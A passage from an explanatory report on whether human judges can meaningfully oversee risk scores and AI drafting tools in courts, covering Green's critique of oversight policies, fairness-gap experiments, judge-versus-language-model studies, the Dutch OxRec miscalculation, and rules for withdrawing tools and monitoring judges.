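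| Fall in errors | Training cases with known answers | Real bail cases |
|---|---|---|
| From 30% to 20% | 290 | 1,000 |
| From 30% to 25% | 1,250 | 4,100 |
| From 30% to 27% | 3,550 | 11,300 |

By this estimate, even the full Dane County trial was too small to reliably detect a fall of five points. Adjusting for defendants' characteristics would reduce the required sample size somewhat. A small court would still need many years to collect enough bail cases, so it would have to join with other courts that use the same tool and similar procedures.

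Training cases are more practical. Fifty judges who each decide 50 files, half of them with the tool, would produce the 2,500 decisions needed for both groups. At five minutes a file, each judge would spend a little over four hours. Recruiting more judges is much better than giving more files to the same few, because a thousand decisions by one person mainly show how that person uses the tool.

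## Deciding whether to keep, restrict or withdraw a tool

Before any test is large enough to show whether a tool helps their judges, most courts will have to decide whether to keep it, limit it to certain tasks or stop using it. When the results are unclear, that decision depends largely on whether the court has to prove that oversight works or its critics have to prove that it doesn't.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

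In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) puts the burden of justifying a tool on the institution that wants it. He surveyed 41 documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and court rulings. Twenty, including the GDPR, restrict decisions that rest "solely" on automation. Fourteen, including *State v. Loomis*, rely on human discretion. The other seven ask for "meaningful" human input, which broadly means that the person can disagree with the tool, understands it and weighs other information.

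Green first objects that people can't do what these policies expect of them. Having someone click "approve" is enough to get around a ban on solely automated decisions. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and he cites much of the research on harmful overrides by American judges. He also cites the experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong advice, and older research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

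A risk score can also lead a judge to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, as happened in experiments with judges, law students and lay people. Carter's judge might reject the recommended level and still, without noticing, think more about whether Carter will be arrested again than about whether he will lose his job while in jail.

Green's second objection is that requiring oversight itself does harm, because it makes a poor tool look safe and shifts the blame to the person using it. He cites a man whom Detroit police arrested after a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had been careless, but they hadn't chosen the system. In the tenancy court, a judge who signs a bad draft would answer for it, while the officials who bought the assistant and sent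 her forty drafts that morning might not.

Green also finds a contradiction in *Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court praised risk scores for improving decisions but upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that a score is useful only if it changes some decisions, and that it must then be good enough to do so.

He proposes that an agency publish a written justification before it uses a tool. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the tool was. For the rest, the role of the tool would depend on how far it has earned trust through open and rigorous testing, and on how much discretion the decision needs:

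| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy tool | Humans decide, with the tool only where research shows a benefit | Humans decide alone |
| Trustworthy tool | The tool mostly decides | Humans decide, with the tool only where research shows a benefit |

If the agency plans to have people oversee the tool, it must first test whether they can do so, starting with lay people and then moving to practitioners. The public or an elected body then approves or rejects the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, does with surveillance technology.

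Bail decisions need a lot of discretion, so the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) belongs in the right-hand column. The Dane County trial found no clear benefit from the PSA, so Green's scheme would have left bail decisions there to the judge alone.

### Replies to Green

The evidence suggests that some people oversee algorithms well, but a court can't assume its own judges are among them. In the study of 62 bail judges, about one in ten did better than the tool. Green himself mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

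Another reply is that people are owed a human judge for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, an article on the right to a fair trial, accepts that human judges are biased too, but argues that AI adjudication could damage people's sense that the procedure is fair. Carter may want someone to hear him out even if a formula would reach the same result.

Green largely agrees. He rejects automatic decisions in such cases and thinks individual justice requires human judgment. The reply is therefore a reason to keep the judge, but not the tool. A court can give Carter everything he is owed on this view by withdrawing the score and leaving the decision to the judge.

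The argument that poor oversight is better than none is harder to dismiss. A judge who misses most errors may still catch the worst ones, such as a draft decision that would evict the wrong tenant. In Dane County, the judge gave signature bonds to nearly half of the people for whom the tool recommended cash bail.

Poor oversight can, though, make decisions less accurate than no oversight would, as with the invented Judge A, who overrode advice regardless of its merit. The argument is strongest where the tool's errors are serious and easy to recognise and the judge would otherwise accept its output.

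It also assumes that the court would use the tool either way. If a court would never let a program set bail by itself, a weakly supervised tool replaces a judge working without a tool, not an unsupervised tool, and the weak oversight makes that change acceptable.

### Why a human reviewer reassures people

Experiments on public opinion suggest that even very weak oversight can have this effect. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that ordinary people consider proceedings before a machine less fair than those before a human judge. They called this difference the human-AI fairness gap.

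*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two later experiments, with 7,651 participants, that tested whether a human reviewer closes the gap. Participants assessed sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. A 2025 seminar abstract from the Tinbergen Institute describes a version of the design in which the human's review was either thorough or brief.

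Adding the reviewer closed the fairness gap even when the review was minimal. The gap closed fully among white and conservative participants but only partly among black liberals, who still saw some difference between purely human and reviewed decisions. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, likewise found that people viewed joint decisions by a human and an AI much like human ones.

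This supports Green's worry about false security. If people rate a token review as highly as a careful one, a court can gain public acceptance by adding a judge's signature, and giving the judge time to read the file adds little to that acceptance. Chen and colleagues use "human-washing" for the risk that nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate.

On a more charitable reading, participants may have valued having a person who makes the final decision and can be held responsible for it, rather than close scrutiny itself. That would be sensible, but the arrangement is worth having only if that person can actually depart from the tool's output, and outsiders can't easily tell whether she can.

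The participants had nothing at stake and judged cases that were only described to them, so a tenant who loses her home after a two-minute review may feel differently. Even so, a court should not count a lack of complaints or a good satisfaction survey score as evidence that its oversight works.

### When the tool is better than the judge

Oversight causes a different problem if the tool outperforms the judge, because most overrides then make decisions worse. If a tool is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and a judge overrides 10% of its advice at random, she corrects about 5 errors but changes about 95 right answers to wrong ones. The number of right decisions falls from 950 to about 860.

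The classic evidence for better tools is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018), which simulated bail decisions in New York City. It estimated that an algorithm releasing as many people as the judges did could have cut crime, measured mainly by missed hearings, by up to 24.7%, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more crime. But no judge received the algorithm's advice, and courts that adopted risk scores have seen much smaller effects.

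More recent work compares judges with language models on questions of law. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment, and varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was. When precedent supported the conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only about 40% of the judges did. Telling the model to take sympathy into account didn't make it do so.

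*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested GPT-5, a newer model than GPT-4o, on a more ordinary dispute taken from an experiment with 61 federal judges. A woman is badly injured in a car that her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, but Nebraska law has no cap. The judge must decide which law applies. Wyoming applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment's designers took to be the state where both people lived.

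GPT-5 gave the designers' answer in all 200 runs, as did Gemini 3 Pro. The judges gave it 52% of the time. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party.

Part of this difference may not be error. Posner and Saran think that South Dakota's standard allows more than one answer. The judges also applied the cap in only 31% of cases, although the designers' reading of the law required it in 46%, so Posner and Saran suspect that many judges found it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation.

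Wyoming's rule leaves no such room. If the four Wyoming versions of the case are weighted equally, the published figures imply that judges followed the rule about 77% of the time, so a gap of 23 points remains even without the South Dakota cases. The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks, so they might have done better in their own courtrooms.

A judge who refuses to apply a cap that plainly applies has made a legal error, even if many people would share her motive. Legal realists, who think that judges do and sometimes should look beyond the formal rules, would say that such departures help the law develop. A higher score therefore can't settle whether GPT-5 is the better judge here, because the answer depends on how one thinks judges should decide cases.

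Among the older models in the same experiment, GPT-4o followed the law in 90% of runs, but GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released later, did so in only 50%. GPT-4.1 was right every time under South Dakota's standard and wrong every time under Wyoming's rule, apparently because it always chose the state where both people lived. A South Dakota court testing it on this dispute would have found no errors, while a Wyoming court that switched to it from GPT-4o would have started getting wrong answers in every such case.

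Courts can also control the tool itself instead of relying only on the judge. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, start from the view that the human in the loop "can only do so much". They tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on freedom-of-assembly cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The newer models did well unaided. Their results and reasons came closer to the Court's when a search program supplied relevant passages from the Court's guide to its case law or a structured map of its legal tests. The study used the Court's own decisions as the benchmark, so it can't show that a model decides better than judges.

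If a court is convinced that its tool predicts better than its judges, it could ask them to concentrate on information the tool lacks. Carter's judge could then depart from the score freely because of the threat to his neighbour. If her only reason was that she thought the formula gave his age too much weight, a colleague could review her reasoning, though she would still make the decision. The distinction between these two reasons is less clear at sentencing, where judges have aims other than prediction.

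### A Dutch tool that miscalculated for years

The three organisations that make up the Dutch probation service use a risk tool called OxRec when they advise prosecutors, judges and prisons. The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined OxRec in 2025. According to its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("risky use of algorithms"), the tool had not made a correct prediction since the service introduced it in 2018.

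The fault was in the service's software, not the published model. The software had swapped the formulas for people in detention and people outside it, which made detained people look less risky and the others more risky. It also used 0.512 instead of 0.571 as the weight for drug problems. Using simulations, the inspectorate estimated that correct software would have put about 21% of people in a different category for general reoffending, usually a higher one, and about 6% in a different category for violent reoffending.

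The errors in OxRec went unnoticed for years, even though people oversaw its use throughout. Probation officers formed their own structured assessment and used the score as a "mirror" to check it, and a judge made the final decision. An officer who sees a risk of 40% where the right figure is 30% cannot detect the error from one person's file, because either figure is compatible with whatever that person does next. Finding the errors required comparing the software with the published formula.

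Oversight was also weaker than the service's policy suggested. According to training materials, the tool only supported officers' judgment, but according to an internal podcast, their judgment without it was no better than tossing a coin. The inspectorate also found that officers knew too little about how OxRec works to recognise when it was less reliable.

The inspectorate warned the service's leaders in July 2025. They repaired the swapped formulas that autumn and paused the tool on 12 February 2026. In the letter to parliament announcing the pause, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid explains that a pause affected many officers' daily work and needed careful preparation. That may be true, but the service could have prepared a fallback before it started using the tool.

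During the pause, officers would make their assessments without the OxRec score and have a colleague check them. The service planned to bring the tool back after verifying the software and making other improvements. It also had to examine whether the tool's use of income and a neighbourhood score discriminated against people with a migration background. The government later told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that using such factors can be justified under strict conditions.

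The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid told parliament that nobody could establish whether the errors had changed the advice or any court's decision, because the advice always rested on human judgment that no one could reconstruct afterwards. This is close to what Green fears. The officer's involvement was supposed to protect people from a faulty score, but now keeps them from finding out whether the score harmed them. If officers had recorded their own risk level before opening OxRec, the service could at least have looked for cases in which they changed it after seeing the score.

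The pause did not depend on the AI Act. The inspectorate considers OxRec a high-risk system, but expects the Act to apply to it only from 2030.

### Grounds for restricting or withdrawing a tool

A court should decide what would make it stop using a tool before it has trained its judges and reorganised its hearings around it. Workable grounds might include these:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
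| The software doesn't match the approved formula | Suspend it until someone has verified the repair |
| One of its outputs hardly beats guessing | Hide that output, as Multnomah County did with the PSA's violence flag |
| Judges make more errors with the tool than without it | Suspend it, change how the advice appears and test again |
| It works for some tasks only | Restrict it to those tasks |
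| The vendor replaces the underlying model | Stop using it for drafts until the new version passes the same test |
| Judges have no time to check its output | Send them fewer drafts, or none |
| A test ends without a clear result | Apply a default that the court chose in advance |

The first finding is easy to check for. A clerk could calculate the PSA scores of a hundred invented defendants by hand, compare them with the program's scores, and repeat this after every update. A generated draft has no single correct version to compare it with, so the court needs a set of closed files whose main legal points experienced judges have already agreed on.

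The last row will probably matter most often. In a hypothetical test with 1,250 decisions in each group, judges make errors in 30% of cases without the tool and 29% with it. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the error rate runs from a 4.6-point decrease to a 2.6-point increase. With these results, a court would withdraw the tool if it required proof of benefit, but keep it if it required proof of harm.

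The default should depend on the stakes. Green's rule seems right for a score that affects someone's liberty, and permission to use the score should lapse unless the court can show a benefit by a fixed date. A court can keep a program that only finds published judgments as long as nobody has found serious harm, because a judge can check each result in a minute. The tenancy assistant falls between these two, so its court might keep it for undisputed arrears and withdraw it from cases where a tenant could lose her home.

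This default is hard on small courts, which may never have enough cases to prove anything. They could rely on a larger court's trial if they use the same tool in a similar way. The default also favours decisions made without a tool, although nobody has had to justify those in the same way and unaided judges treat similar defendants very differently. A court that withdraws a score should therefore keep measuring how consistent its judges are.

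Withdrawing a tool can also fail to stop judges from using AI. Many judges in Pakistan used AI even without the official chatbot. If the tenancy court switched off its assistant and offered nothing else, some judges might paste files into a public chatbot, and the court would no longer have logs of how they used AI. The court could keep a plain search tool available and say clearly which uses it has stopped.

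A court that withdraws a faulty tool also needs to know which past cases the tool affected, so that it can tell the parties while they can still appeal. That requires a list of those cases and the version of the software used in each. Logs kept only for the AI Act's six-month minimum would have been of little use for a fault that lasted seven years.

### Monitoring judges without controlling them

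Several of these grounds depend on records of what judges do with the tool's advice. Green wants agencies to track overrides, for instance to check for racial disparities, and to keep tracking them after adoption because people's use of a tool changes over time. This is ordinary management for probation officers, but judges have to be independent. If a court president can see that a judge overrides the tool in 40% of her cases, even a friendly question may lead her to override it less often.

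The Chinese alerts that make judges justify unusual rulings to their superiors show how monitoring can turn into control. France has gone far in the other direction, and since 2019 its law has prohibited people from reusing the identity data of judges in published decisions to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict those judges' professional practices. This protects judges from pressure, but a similar ban covering a court's internal records would make it very hard to find out whether its judges oversee a tool well.

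Group figures are safer than figures for individual judges, although an average hides the few judges who do better than a tool. Estimates for individual judges can be too imprecise to rank them, as in the study of bail judges, so courts lose less than it might seem by giving their leaders only group results.

A research body outside the court could hold the records. It would report group results to the court and each judge's own figures to that judge alone. Rules would bar anyone from using the figures for promotion, discipline or the assignment of cases, so the court could use them only to change the tool, the training or the procedure. A court with four judges would have to pool its data with other courts, because everyone there could guess whose figures were whose.

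This protects the judge better than it protects Carter. If she regularly jails people because they look insolent, only she and the researchers will know, and an appeal court will see only a single case with plausible reasons. The researchers could release her figures when an appeal court orders it on concrete grounds. But judges who expect this may follow the tool whenever they are in doubt, and the monitoring would then cause some of the over-reliance it is meant to detect.
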